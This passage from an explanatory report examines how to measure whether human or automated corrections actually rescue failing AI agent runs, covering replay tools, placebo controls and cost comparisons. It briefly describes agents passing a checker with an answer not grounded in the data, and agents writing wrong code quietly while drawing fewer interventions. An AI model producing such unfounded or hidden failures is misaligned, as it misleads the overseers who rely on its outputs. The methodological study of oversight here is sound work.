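A change in the mix of tasks could produce a fall of that size without any improvement. Suppose people intervene 0.2 times in an easy task and once in a hard one. If the share of easy tasks rises from 50% to 80%, the average falls from 0.6 interventions per task to 0.36, or by 40%. Separating tasks by difficulty avoids this problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the company's own researchers, grouping tasks by how long a person would need for them. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention, which an average dominated by short tasks could hide.

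Interruption rates also vary with users' experience. Anthropic found that people with around 10 Claude Code sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Yet newer users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and step in when something goes wrong. Two equally good agents could therefore have different interruption rates if one had more experienced users.

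People may also supervise agents less on harder tasks. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each action becomes impractical when a task has many steps. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

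A randomized test can rule out most of these explanations. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program at Meta that monitors a coding agent and sends it advice when it ignores instructions, repeats itself or keeps misusing a tool. For 15 days, the researchers turned the program on for a random half of the agent's normal traffic. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session in that half, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time if the program had no effect. Easier tasks or a newer model probably don't explain the difference, because they would have affected both halves equally. The engineers could not see the program's advice, so they had no obvious reason to supervise that half less closely.

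The experiment shows that Wink reduced interventions, but not that the code got better, because the published results don't show whether the engineers' tasks succeeded. An agent that stopped repeating itself but quietly wrote the wrong code would also attract fewer interventions. Nanda and colleagues report that the agent recovered in about 90% of the runs where Wink stepped in once. But a language model judged recovery by whether the problem had stopped and the agent was making progress. Some of those agents would also have recovered without advice. Good advice can also increase human input. When the agent had drifted from its instructions, Wink sometimes caused it to stop and consult the engineer, which the researchers considered justified.

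The number can also depend on how the harness defines an intervention. *CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to repair failed engineering simulations, such as calculations of the stress in a beam. It ran 50 tasks three times with each method. The zero-intervention rate is the share of runs that the harness logged as fully autonomous.

| Method | Runs completed | Zero-intervention rate |
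|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the error and rewrites the script | 93% | 84% |
| Fixed rules correct the script | 77% | 0% |
| No repair | 69% | 0% |

The middle method scored zero because its harness required a confirmation before running a corrected script. Removing that step could raise the rate without improving any repairs. In the bottom row, more than two-thirds of runs finished on the first attempt with no repair, yet the harness logged none of them as fully autonomous. Lin and colleagues take the gap between 84% and zero as evidence for repair by a language model, but much of it probably reflects how the harness assigned the scores.

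The completion rates are better evidence because all three methods were tested on the same tasks, although the language model had up to four attempts and the fixed rules had two. A run counted as complete if it produced any image of the results, even a wrong one, so two people scored the output without knowing which method had produced it. They also ranked the language model first. No engineer repaired the failed simulations, so the experiment cannot show how much human work the language model saved.

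## Did the correction cause the success?

When an operator corrects a failing run and the agent then succeeds, the log records a rescue, but the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. To tell whether the correction caused the success, researchers need a control, another attempt without the correction.

### Why a second try flatters any repair

Suppose an airline tests its agent on 100 tasks. The agent has a 90% chance of success on 40 of them and a 50% chance on 30, and it always fails the other 30. The airline runs every task once, keeps the failures and runs those again without changing anything. On average, this happens:

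| Chance of success | Tasks | Failures on the first run | Rescued by a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 11.1 |

The rerun rescues about 11 of the 49 failures, or 23%, without human help. If an operator sent the agent a useless message before each second attempt, the message would appear to have rescued those 23%. With up to three reruns per task, the figure would be 35%.

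If the airline had also rerun the 51 successes, about 11 of them would have failed, and the success rate would have stayed at 51%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Because the airline retries only the failures, it sees only the tasks that improve by chance. Net gain, the number of rescued tasks minus the number of broken ones, avoids this bias if every task is run both with and without help.

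The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let *p* be a task's chance of success, and assume that attempts are independent. The agent fails the first run with probability 1 − *p*, and it fails the first run and then passes the second with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging each over all tasks (written E) gives the share of failures that a plain rerun rescues:

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / E[1 − *p*]

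In the example, this is 0.111/0.49, or 0.227. The airline can't calculate it from its overall success rate alone, because it also depends on how much *p* varies between tasks. The formula can be rewritten as *μ* − *σ*²/(1 − *μ*), where *μ* is the average of *p* and *σ*² is its variance. A rerun would rescue 51% of the failures if all 100 tasks had a 51% chance of success, but none if 51 tasks always succeeded and 49 always failed. The airline therefore has to rerun some failures to measure the rate. If its operators rescue 20 of the 49 failures and a plain rerun would rescue 11, their corrections account for about nine of the rescues.

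### Rebuilding a run up to the correction

A plain rerun is an imperfect control for a correction made partway through a run. It starts from the beginning, so the agent may never make the mistake that the operator corrected. If the operator stepped in at step 40, the control should keep the same first 39 steps.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe SymTrace, a tool that rebuilds a run from its log. It works with teams of agents and has four stages:

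1. **Record.** While the agents work, SymTrace logs every request they send to a model or tool, the result, and its place in the sequence. It also saves the task, the starting state and the settings.
2. **Rebuild.** The harness restarts the agents from the same starting state. Whenever they send a request, SymTrace checks that it matches the log and returns the recorded result, without contacting the model or tool. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops.
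3. **Correct.** At the chosen step, SymTrace adds the correction to the request and sends it to the model.
4. **Continue live.** From then on, the model and tools produce new results, and the run can take a different course.

SymTrace returns the agents to the same state by giving them the same results as before, whereas AGDebugger loads a saved copy of each agent's state. In the airline example, the agent would look up M05KNL and receive the recorded reservation. Just before it saved the business-class change, it would receive the employee's correction and continue live.

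Luan and colleagues gave 200 web tasks to three teams of agents and collected 536 failed runs. They rebuilt each run up to the step where the failure began, then let it continue without a correction. The same failure recurred in 81% of these replays, compared with 68% of plain reruns. Most of the runs had only two or three events before the failure, and for those the difference was about 10 percentage points. For runs with at least nine, it was about 26 points. Replay is therefore most useful for long runs, which are also the hardest for people to diagnose.

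### Whole-task retries and one targeted correction

Luan and colleagues then tried six ways to repair the 536 failures. Three methods restarted the whole task up to three times and stopped at the first success. The other three replayed the task once from a chosen step.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Rerun after the agents review their own failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
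| Rerun with advice from a critic agent | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with a targeted correction | 1 | 20.15% |

For the targeted correction, SymTrace used fixed rules and a language model to check for symptoms such as a broken requirement, a repeated action or an error the agents ignored. It then rebuilt the run up to the step where the symptom appeared and added an instruction to suit that symptom. If an agent was repeating itself, for instance, the instruction was to choose an action that made progress.

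Self-review and outside criticism did no better than rerunning the task with no advice. Earlier studies reported that such feedback raises success over several rounds, but each round also gives the agent another attempt, which may succeed by chance.

The reruns also turned many successes into failures. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed, even with the model at its least random setting. That is about 28 lost successes per round, while the plain reruns rescued 37 failures in up to three rounds. As in the airline example, similar numbers of runs changed in each direction by chance. The rescue rate looks low mainly because there were initially so many more failures than successes.

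Even a rerun that passes the checker may not have fixed anything. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The agents never found the weather records, because the text they extracted from the web pages didn't include them. In a plain rerun, the agents answered 30%, which the checker accepted, but they said they had based the answer on general historical patterns.

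The targeted correction rescued nearly three times as many failures as the plain reruns, even though it used one attempt and they used three, so extra attempts can't explain its advantage. It isn't clear how much of that advantage came from choosing a good step and how much from the instruction. Luan and colleagues didn't replay the suspicious steps without an instruction, which would have shown how often the agents succeed from those points without help.

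### Subtracting a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026) add this control in *ReplayRCA*. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where an agent issues refunds, cancels orders, adjusts stock and e-mails customers. After the agent fails a task, another model reads the whole run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The harness restores the shop to its state before that step and carries out the replacement, then the original agent continues alone.

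The harness then does the same with the agent's own action. This is the placebo replay, which gives the agent the same fresh start without the correction. Each version has *k* = 5 continuations. Let *a* be the agent's own action at step *t*, let *b* be the replacement, and let *Y*ⱼ be 1 if continuation *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails. The score, called causal repair, is

(1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *b*) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*)

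In one run, an agent handling a claim for late deliveries sent the customer an e-mail that failed the checker. The table shows four of the corrections that models proposed, with scores in percentage points.

| Model | Step | Replacement action | Successes with correction | Successes with placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | Send a different e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
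| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Gemini's correction looks harmful when compared with the placebo, because the agent would probably have succeeded from that step if left alone. Without that comparison, the correction would only look useless.

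Canale and Soulis wanted failures that luck alone would rarely fix. The agents made 792 first attempts, and the researchers gave each of the 124 clear failures two more tries. They kept a failure only if the agent also failed at least one of those tries, which left 78. They then replayed the agent's own action five times at the run's first irreversible step and dropped every failure in which more than one replay succeeded, which left 62. On average, 3.5% of the replays for those 62 failures succeeded. In the airline example, keeping only tasks that failed twice would have a similar effect, because another rerun would succeed on only 11% of the remaining tasks instead of 23%.

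Luck still mattered after this filtering. When the researchers replayed the agent's own action at a random step of the 62 runs, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. The 3.5% figure was probably too low, because the researchers kept the runs whose five replays happened to go badly. The chance of recovery also depends on the step, as the table shows, so a placebo has to start from the same step as the correction.

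Of the 13 models that diagnosed the 62 failures, Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval +40 to +63). Its corrections succeeded 55.8% of the time, which implies that the placebo succeeded about 4.5% of the time at the same steps. GPT-6 Astra's corrections succeeded more often than Claude Opus 5.5's (49.7% versus 45.5%), but both models scored +42.9 because Astra chose steps from which the agent was more likely to recover anyway. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

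The scores apply only to persistent failures, and mostly to weaker agents. Of the 62 failures, 41 came from one small model. When the researchers tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which succeeded on 92% of its first attempts, only three passed the first filter. In placebo replays from these runs, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, so the researchers discarded all three. For an agent that succeeds this often, the easiest repair may be to rerun the task, provided that the failed run did no damage and someone noticed the failure.

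### When no correction works almost as well

In some settings, the agent does nearly as well without the correction. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) studied small mistakes that don't decide the result of a run by themselves, such as a failed search or an invented detail. They found at least one in 54% of successful runs and 75% of failed ones. They then sampled 50 failed and 50 successful runs in each of seven settings. From each mistake in these runs, they made two replays, one with the original step and one with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

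The table shows the share of failed runs that succeeded on replay.

| Agents and questions | No correction | With correction | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, multiple-choice exams | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 |
| MathChat, multiple-choice exams | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 |
| ChatDev, multiple-choice exams | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 |
| MathChat, school maths problems | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 |
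| Magentic-One, assistant tasks | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 |
| MrlX, web research questions | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 |

Corrections helped MathChat a lot on the exams, but it would have solved most of the rescued school maths problems without them. Without the control, corrections would seem to help more on the school maths problems than on the exams. The differences in the last three rows could all be due to chance.

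Some successful runs also failed when replayed. On the web research questions, only 40% of the successful runs succeeded again when replayed with no change, and the corrections made no real difference to that rate. On the exams, correcting a small mistake in MetaGPT's successful runs lowered the share that succeeded again from 98.0% to 91.7%.

The large gains on the exams show that the corrections caused the successes, but not why the corrections worked. Gemini didn't see the right answers, but it may have been better at the questions than the models it was correcting. If so, a corrected step could contain most of the solution, whereas a person might only have pointed out the error.

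The 42.1% figure casts doubt on an earlier result. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic corrections on failed runs, including those of a MathChat system on the same set of school maths problems. With a correction, 49.0% of the replays succeeded. The researchers ran each correction three times to reduce the effect of chance, but they never ran the same step without one, so their results don't show how much of the success the correction caused. The effect could be small, but subtracting 42.1 from 49.0 wouldn't measure it because the two studies used different models and failed runs.

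DoVer's results on harder tasks are more convincing. On one set of web and file tasks, 17.6% of the corrected replays succeeded, while two methods based on reviewing the final answer fixed none of the 26 failures. But neither method restarted the agents from an earlier step, so they are weaker controls than a placebo replay.

The model that wrote DoVer's corrections also had access to the right answer, but an operator with the answer wouldn't need the agent for tasks like these.

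### One failure, several repairs

A correction can cause a success without revealing the cause of the failure. In the late-delivery run, sending a different e-mail at step 43 and looking up an order at step 34 both helped. In a simpler case from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. An operator could rescue the run either by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the amount.

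Ma and colleagues also found that several different corrections can each repair the same failed task. In one run, agents had to identify the architects of a Chicago building from a clue in NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day archive. They made four attempts, including scrolling through the archive, using a calendar and guessing web addresses. People who labelled the run blamed a single step in the first attempt. DoVer's correction to that step, to search by date and keyword, led to the right answer. But the later attempts had their own mistakes. In the calendar attempt, for example, the lead agent asked for a click on a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated. An operator could reasonably have corrected either mistake.

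Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 such labels and judged 14 uncertain. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its apparent errors may have been reasonable diagnoses. In SymTrace's dataset, three trained annotators all chose the same step in 74% of the failures.

*CausalFlow* (2026) picks the successful correction closest in wording to the original step. This is a sensible way to keep a repair small, but the smallest edit may not fix the original mistake. For example, changing a refund from €20 to €30 is a very small edit, but it doesn't teach the agent to read the policy.

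Some failures also need more than one correction. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a team in which two agents sent numbers to a third, which combined them. In eight cases the researchers corrupted both numbers, and fixing only one never rescued the run. Someone testing one correction at a time would have concluded that neither message mattered. Booking M05KNL would be similar if the checker required both the right cabin and the customer's approval. An employee who fixed only the cabin would still see a failure, even though the wrong cabin was part of the problem.

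A correction can also fail because the agent doesn't carry it out. For 57 of the 99 corrections on DoVer's harder GAIA tasks, the researchers couldn't tell whether the diagnosis was right, often for this reason. One correction was to jump to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three of these cases.

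When several repairs are good, the operator's choice among them matters little for a single task, but it matters for re-teaching. The instruction "check every order before you calculate the compensation" might help the next customer, while "send this e-mail" won't.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Operators usually have to act during a run, before they know how it will end. Canale and Soulis also tested this situation. A supervising model reviewed each irreversible action in the recorded runs before it took effect, and could replace one action per run. The 62 failures were mixed with 25 successful runs, without labels showing which runs would fail.

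GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards, scoring +45.2. On the same 62 failures, it scored +30.6 as a live supervisor, the lowest of the five supervisors tested. The 14.5-point difference was statistically significant. Three other models did both jobs and showed no clear difference between their two scores.

Sol may have done worse because it stepped in too early and left too much to the agent. In 81% of its live corrections, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent could still repeat its mistake after reading. When Sol diagnosed a failure afterwards, it knew the run had failed and could place its correction at the mistake.

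DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, scored +43.5 on the failing runs when supervising live. Its score over all 87 runs was close to that of the best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. An airline choosing a supervisor should therefore test candidates on live runs rather than pick the one that writes the best explanations. The same may be true when choosing human supervisors, but this experiment didn't include any.

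The supervisors' false alarms did almost no harm here, unlike those of the automated critic in *The Intervention Paradox*. The supervisors mostly replaced one refund or e-mail with another, and the agent still completed the task. False alarms may do more harm in other kinds of work.

### Testing a person's correction

All the corrections in these experiments came from language models. The same control would work for a person's correction, and the person would have to write it only once. Suppose an employee interrupts the M05KNL run just before the agent saves the business-class change, and writes that the customer wants economy and has approved two particular flights. The airline could test the message as follows:

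1. Restore the conversation and a test copy of the booking database to the moment before the employee stepped in.
2. Let the agent continue five times with the employee's message.
3. Let it continue five times with no message, starting with the action it was about to take.
4. Let it continue five times with an empty prompt such as "Please continue carefully".
5. Compare the three success rates.

The empty prompt matters because a typed correction also interrupts the agent, and the interruption alone might make it check its work. To test a takeover, the airline would replay the employee's clicks in one set of runs and let the agent choose its own actions in the other.

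If the agent succeeded in all five runs with the employee's message and in one of five without it, the message would have raised its success rate by an estimated 80 points. Five runs are too few to judge the effect of a single correction, so the airline would need to average over many corrections. Canale and Soulis estimate that it takes about 84 failures to distinguish two models whose scores are 10 points apart, and comparing two employees would probably take at least as many.

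The airline should test every run in which an employee stepped in, including those that would have succeeded anyway. If it tested only the failures that employees rescued, it would favor runs that succeeded by luck and miss runs that employees caused to fail. The control without a message also accounts for agents that recover on their own, as they did from about half of the errors in ReInBench.

A replay can be harder when the customer is still in the conversation, because the agent may ask them a new question that the log doesn't answer. The airline could stop the replay there, go back to the customer or use a simulated user, and each choice could change the result. Even a successful test wouldn't show how much the employee's judgement contributed, as opposed to the facts in the message.

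### What replay cannot restore

As with other resets, what the agent reads in a replay can stop matching the outside world. Suppose the agent saved a booking at step 20 and the replay goes live at step 30. SymTrace returns the recorded message that the booking went through, but doesn't save the booking again. If the database has since been reset, the agent may look for the booking at step 31 and find nothing. If the database hasn't been reset, the agent may find the booking along with everything else that changed after step 30 of the original run.

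Luan and colleagues therefore consider a replay valid only if the later steps don't depend on any change the agent made earlier, the researchers reset the environment and safely repeat the change, or the service can return to a saved state. Their own tests included all 536 failures, whether or not they met this condition, and 70 of the 200 original tasks involved changing data, so some of the variation in their results may come from imperfect replays.

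Outside services can also respond differently the second time. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia's rate limit blocked a request that had succeeded in the original run. Companies update the models behind their services, so a later replay may test a different agent. Running the correction and the placebo close together, in random order, keeps such changes from favouring one of them.

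ReplayRCA avoids most of these problems because its shop is a simulation. Before testing a correction, the harness repeats every earlier action and checks that each result matches the original. Real businesses rarely have such a complete copy of their systems. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) finds that tests of this kind are still uncommon and that irreversible actions, dependence on outside services and cost may limit their use.

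Where replay is impossible, a company can randomize, as Meta did when it switched Wink on for half of its coding agent's traffic. An airline could deliver some corrections immediately and delay others, chosen at random, by a few steps. Randomizing needs many more runs than replay, because each run shows the outcome either with the correction or without it. The airline should delay corrections only for mistakes it can reverse.

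## What must a fair comparison with an automated system hold equal?

Even when a correction causes a success, the airline may not have needed a person to make it. The employee who rescues booking M05KNL knows which cabin the customer wants, can see that the run is going wrong, and gives the agent more time. An automated system with the same facts, warning and extra time might have rescued the booking too. To find out, researchers have to remove each advantage of the assisted system.

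| Advantage of the assisted system | Baseline that removes it |
|---|---|
| The person has facts the agent lacks | The agent gets the same facts at the start |
| The person knows the run has failed | Both sides learn the verdict, or neither does |
| The agent gets more attempts and computation | The agent alone spends the same budget |
| The person diagnoses errors better than the agent | A stronger model or an automated debugger makes the repair |
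| Nobody charges for the person's time | The total cost includes wages, and some people do the tasks without the agent |

Several of these baselines come from research on language models that appeared to correct their own mistakes.

### Who knows that the answer is wrong?

By 2023, several studies had reported that language models improve their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to ask for a revision. The models revised only wrong answers, so revision could not make a right answer wrong.

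Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of review. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy.

| Questions | First answer | After review, with the key | After review, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| Common sense, multiple choice | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| Facts from several documents | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |

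GPT-4 also improved on all three sets with the key and got worse on all three without it. The models couldn't reliably tell which of their answers were right, so they often changed right ones.

A program that can check its answers against the answer key can appear to correct itself just by guessing. The common-sense questions have five options. If a program replaced each wrong answer with a random guess from the other four, and guessed again from the remaining three if that was also wrong, it would fix half the errors on average. This would raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9% without any reasoning.

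These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but an experiment with people can repeat the same mistake. If researchers use a checker to pick out failed runs and give them to operators, the operators know that every run contains an error, which at work they would have to notice first. At the 54% detection rate from the earlier Magentic-UI study, an operator who can repair 60% of known failures would repair only about a third of all failures.

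Researchers can give the verdict to both sides, which lets the automated system rerun a task until it passes, or withhold it from both, which means the system has to choose between its attempts. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but a majority vote of those attempts, on a question with two possible answers, is right only 78% of the time. *AgentTether* (2026) compares repair systems partly on whether they can work without a verdict.

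Verdicts also differ in how much information they contain. In *CausalVerify* (2026), language models wrote programs to estimate causes and effects from data, and each of 162 failed programs got one repair attempt. The model received either the error message or a count of the test runs in which its estimates were unacceptable, with no hint of the size or direction of the error. The repair produced at least one correct result for 22.9% of the programs that had not run, compared with 7.1% of those that had run and given wrong results. An operator in a matched test should get the same message as the model, because an operator who can read the failing test has much more information.

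### Giving the agent the same facts

Huang and colleagues found another flaw in a test where a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The opening prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. In the original study, this feedback raised the share of concepts in the text from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the opening prompt, the model covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. The apparent gain in the original study came from an instruction that the model should have had from the start.

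The same imbalance arises whenever the helper has side information, as the simulated users did in one test of Magentic-UI. For the airline, the remedy is a fact sheet for each task that lists what the customer and the employee know before the run begins and what the customer has authorized. The sheet for M05KNL should include the cabin and the two preferred flights, but also the customer's seat preference, return date and other details that turn out not to matter.

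The airline should write the sheet before anyone repairs the run. If the sheet lists only the facts that operators ended up supplying, somebody has already done part of the agent's work by deciding what was relevant. A harder version of the test puts the sheet in a database that the agent can search, so the agent has access to every fact but still has to realise that it needs one. If the agent succeeds with the printed sheet and fails with the searchable one, its problem is recognising when it needs to look something up.

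### Giving the agent the same budget

Feedback usually comes with another attempt. Huang and colleagues examined a method in which three copies of a model debate a maths problem and revise their answers. After two rounds and nine responses, the copies reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a majority vote over nine independent answers, without debate, reached 88.2%.

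*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) makes the same kind of comparison for programming. A model writes *n* programs, and the harness tests them. For each failure, the model explains the error and writes *r* repaired versions. This takes up to *n* + *nr* programs, so the baseline is the chance that at least one of *n* + *nr* programs written from scratch passes. Both methods can use the test results.

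On a set of difficult programming problems, GPT-4 did best when it spread its budget over many first attempts. Its pass rate was 5% higher with ten programs and one repair each than with 20 fresh programs, but 3% lower with two programs and ten repairs each than with 22 fresh programs. A bad first program can be so far from a solution that further repairs are wasted, while a new attempt may start much closer. Repair was more useful on hard problems, where it raised GPT-3.5's pass rate by up to 34%. On easy problems, the model was better at repairs, but its fresh attempts were also more likely to pass.

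Counting programs works when every attempt is about the same size. Olausson and colleagues also counted the text the models produced and found the same overall pattern. Agent runs vary much more in length, and a repair from step 90 of a 100-step run takes far less computation than starting again. Huang and Lim (2026) propose a shared ledger in *From Trace to Fix*, in which each model call counts as one unit and each check or repair counts as a number of units fixed in advance. They report tokens, time and money separately. In one of their example runs, eight checks and two repairs used up the budget of twelve units before the system could test whether the repairs had worked, and the task failed.

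Rerunning a task isn't always a good use of the budget. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) credits a repair only with successes beyond the 16% that plain resampling achieves. But when a tool was broken, retrying returned the same bad result. The best intervention was to stop, and a program that detected loops ended these runs after 10 steps instead of 30. An operator who does the same saves money without rescuing the task, and only a measure of cost would show that benefit.

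### How good are automated repairers?

A person may do better than the agent's own review simply because the agent is bad at reviewing. Olausson and colleagues tested this by changing only the explanation of the error. 33.3% of GPT-4's repairs passed when it explained its own failed programs, compared with 52.6% when human programmers wrote the explanations. These success rates don't account for the programmers' time.

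Olausson and colleagues also replaced the weaker models' explanations with those of stronger models, and this beat both self-repair and fresh attempts at every budget. GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study, so they could not replace the programmers with a stronger one. Stronger models now exist, so a person who repairs an agent's run should be compared with the best available model as well as the agent itself.

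Atla's *Why Deep Research Agents Fail* describes a comparison in which people and models took the same role in an agent's run, where they could inspect a step and correct it before the agent went on. Huang and Lim add a control by giving every repairer the same independently verified report of the fault. Without it, a good repairer can lose because it received a bad diagnosis.

Recent automated systems make serious opponents, but they received very different information.

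| System | Failures it tried to repair | Successes | What it had to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERSE | 298 coding runs | 50.3% with one edit, 67.1% with up to five | The task, the full run and the failing tests |
| AgentDebugX | 73 assistant tasks | 13 (18%) in one rerun | A record of the run, which had already failed |
| CUADebug | 144 desktop tasks | 43 (30%) | The task, actions and screenshots, with the restart point chosen by people |

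*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. A language model read each failed run and chose a step to edit, then the original coding agent continued from there. A repair counted only if the agent passed twice. The repairing model never saw the reference solution, but it did see which tests had failed, so a human compared with it should see them too.

It is hard to tell how many of these failures needed a repair, because the same agent had solved every task in another run and Wang and colleagues report no replays without the edit. If the agent had a 70% chance of succeeding from the chosen step without an edit, it would pass twice in a row 49% of the time, almost exactly the rate with one edit. Its true chance could be much lower, in which case the repairs account for most of the successes.

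*AgentDebugX*, an open-source debugging toolkit, has a better comparison. It repaired 13 of the 73 failures in a single rerun, while three self-correction methods repaired between four and six. Since Luan and colleagues found that self-review did no better than plain reruns, the toolkit probably repaired many more failures than a plain rerun would have. It did this even though its diagnoses are often wrong. On a separate benchmark, it named the right agent and step at most 28.8% of the time with the small model for which the paper gives a figure.

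*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a direct comparison between software and people. It uses failed runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a desktop computer. Two annotators independently looked for the earliest mistake in each run, described the evidence and wrote a correction, then settled their disagreements. An automated debugger produced its own diagnosis from the same kind of record. The agent then tried again with either the annotators' feedback or the debugger's.

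| Help for the agent | Restart just before the mistake | Continue after step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own history only | 20 of 144 | 18 of 144 |
| Its own review | 22 | 20 |
| Automated debugger with memory of earlier failures | 43 | 37 |
| Human-written diagnosis | 46 | 42 |

The annotators' diagnoses rescued three more tasks than the debugger's in one test and five more in the other, differences small enough that they could be due to chance. In the first test, the debugger benefited from human work because the annotators' labels set the restart point. But a version without memory that chose its own restart points still rescued 41 tasks. The second test did not use those labels to choose where to continue.

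The people in CUADebug had a full recording and a second opinion to help them diagnose errors, and the published costs leave out their time. But they could not answer the agent's questions, supply a customer's preferences or take over the mouse. The result is evidence that software can now diagnose this agent's errors nearly as well as people can. It doesn't show that software can replace an operator who is in touch with the customer.

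Other systems work with less information. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that receives only the task and the agent's recent steps, not the score. It used the same small model as the agent, so it had no advantage in general ability. At 200 points where the monitor proposed advice, the researchers ran the agent onward once with the advice and once without. The advised run scored higher in 74 cases, lower in 25 and the same in 101. Checking whether the agent needed advice also mattered. On a shopping benchmark, advice given without this check reduced the average reward to 0.136, from 0.170 for the unassisted agent.

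*DAAF* (2026) reports both the benefit and the damage of a repair system that edits parts of the agent's set-up, such as its instructions. On new telephone-support tasks, the system recovered 62.65% of failures and broke 3.23% of the tasks that had been going well. By the formula from the earlier discussion of interruptions, applying such repairs to every task would fix more tasks than it broke if the agent failed on more than about 5% of them.

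Re-teaching can also be automated. VERSE analyzes an agent's failures and rewrites its prompts, tools and workflow. Its best harness raised the success rate from 34.0% to 42.3% on new Python tasks and from 27.4% to 37.7% on newer tasks in five languages. An airline that wants to know whether its employees write good lessons should compare them with an optimizer like VERSE, giving both the same training tasks.

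### What does the operator cost?

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that evaluations of people working with agents often ignore the burden on the people. Comparing such a team with an automated system at equal budget requires putting a price on human time.

Suppose the agent always fails 30 of the airline's 100 tasks from the previous section because it lacks a fact. Each run costs $0.50. An operator earns $40 an hour, and a repair takes six minutes, which costs $4 in wages plus another $0.50 for the agent to continue. The operator fixes 80% of the failures they receive. Every system compared has a checker that identifies failures, so nobody has to watch the runs, and failed runs do no damage. An operator working without the agent takes five minutes per task and solves 95 of the 100.

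| System | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 51 | $50 |
| Up to two runs | 62 | $75 |
| Up to three runs | 66 | $93 |
| Up to four runs | 68 | $110 |
| One run, then an operator | 90 | $271 |
| Up to three runs, then an operator | 93 | $246 |
| Operator without the agent | 95 | $333 |

As spending on reruns increases, the number of tasks solved rises quickly and then levels off below 70, because no number of reruns will supply a missing fact. An operator can solve more tasks but is expensive. Calling one after three failed runs costs less and solves more than calling one after a single failure. After three runs, a fourth would cost about $8.80 per extra task solved, while an operator costs about $5.60. At $80 an hour, the operator would cost $10.60 per extra task, and the fourth run would be cheaper. The airline should therefore publish the operator's minutes as well as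 the dollars, so that others can use their own wages.

The last row of the table is easy to forget. If operators could make each booking themselves in three minutes, they would solve 95 tasks for $200, and the airline would have no reason to pay them to repair an agent's work. Comparing the assisted agent only with the agent alone would not show this.

Automated systems also involve hidden labour. Somebody wrote the checks, examined old failures and prepared the fact sheets. The airline can divide this time by the number of tasks it expects the system to handle, but shouldn't leave it out. If customers spend two minutes filling in a form so that the agent has their preferences, the total should include that time too.

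### How to run the trial

Suppose the airline has 240 tasks and 12 operators. The automated systems can attempt every task, because the harness can erase their memory between attempts. The airline can run the agent alone, with the fact sheet, with extra runs and with an automated debugger. Each system should attempt each task several times, because results can vary between runs. In the VERSE experiments, half of all changes in whether a validation task passed did not recur on a rerun.

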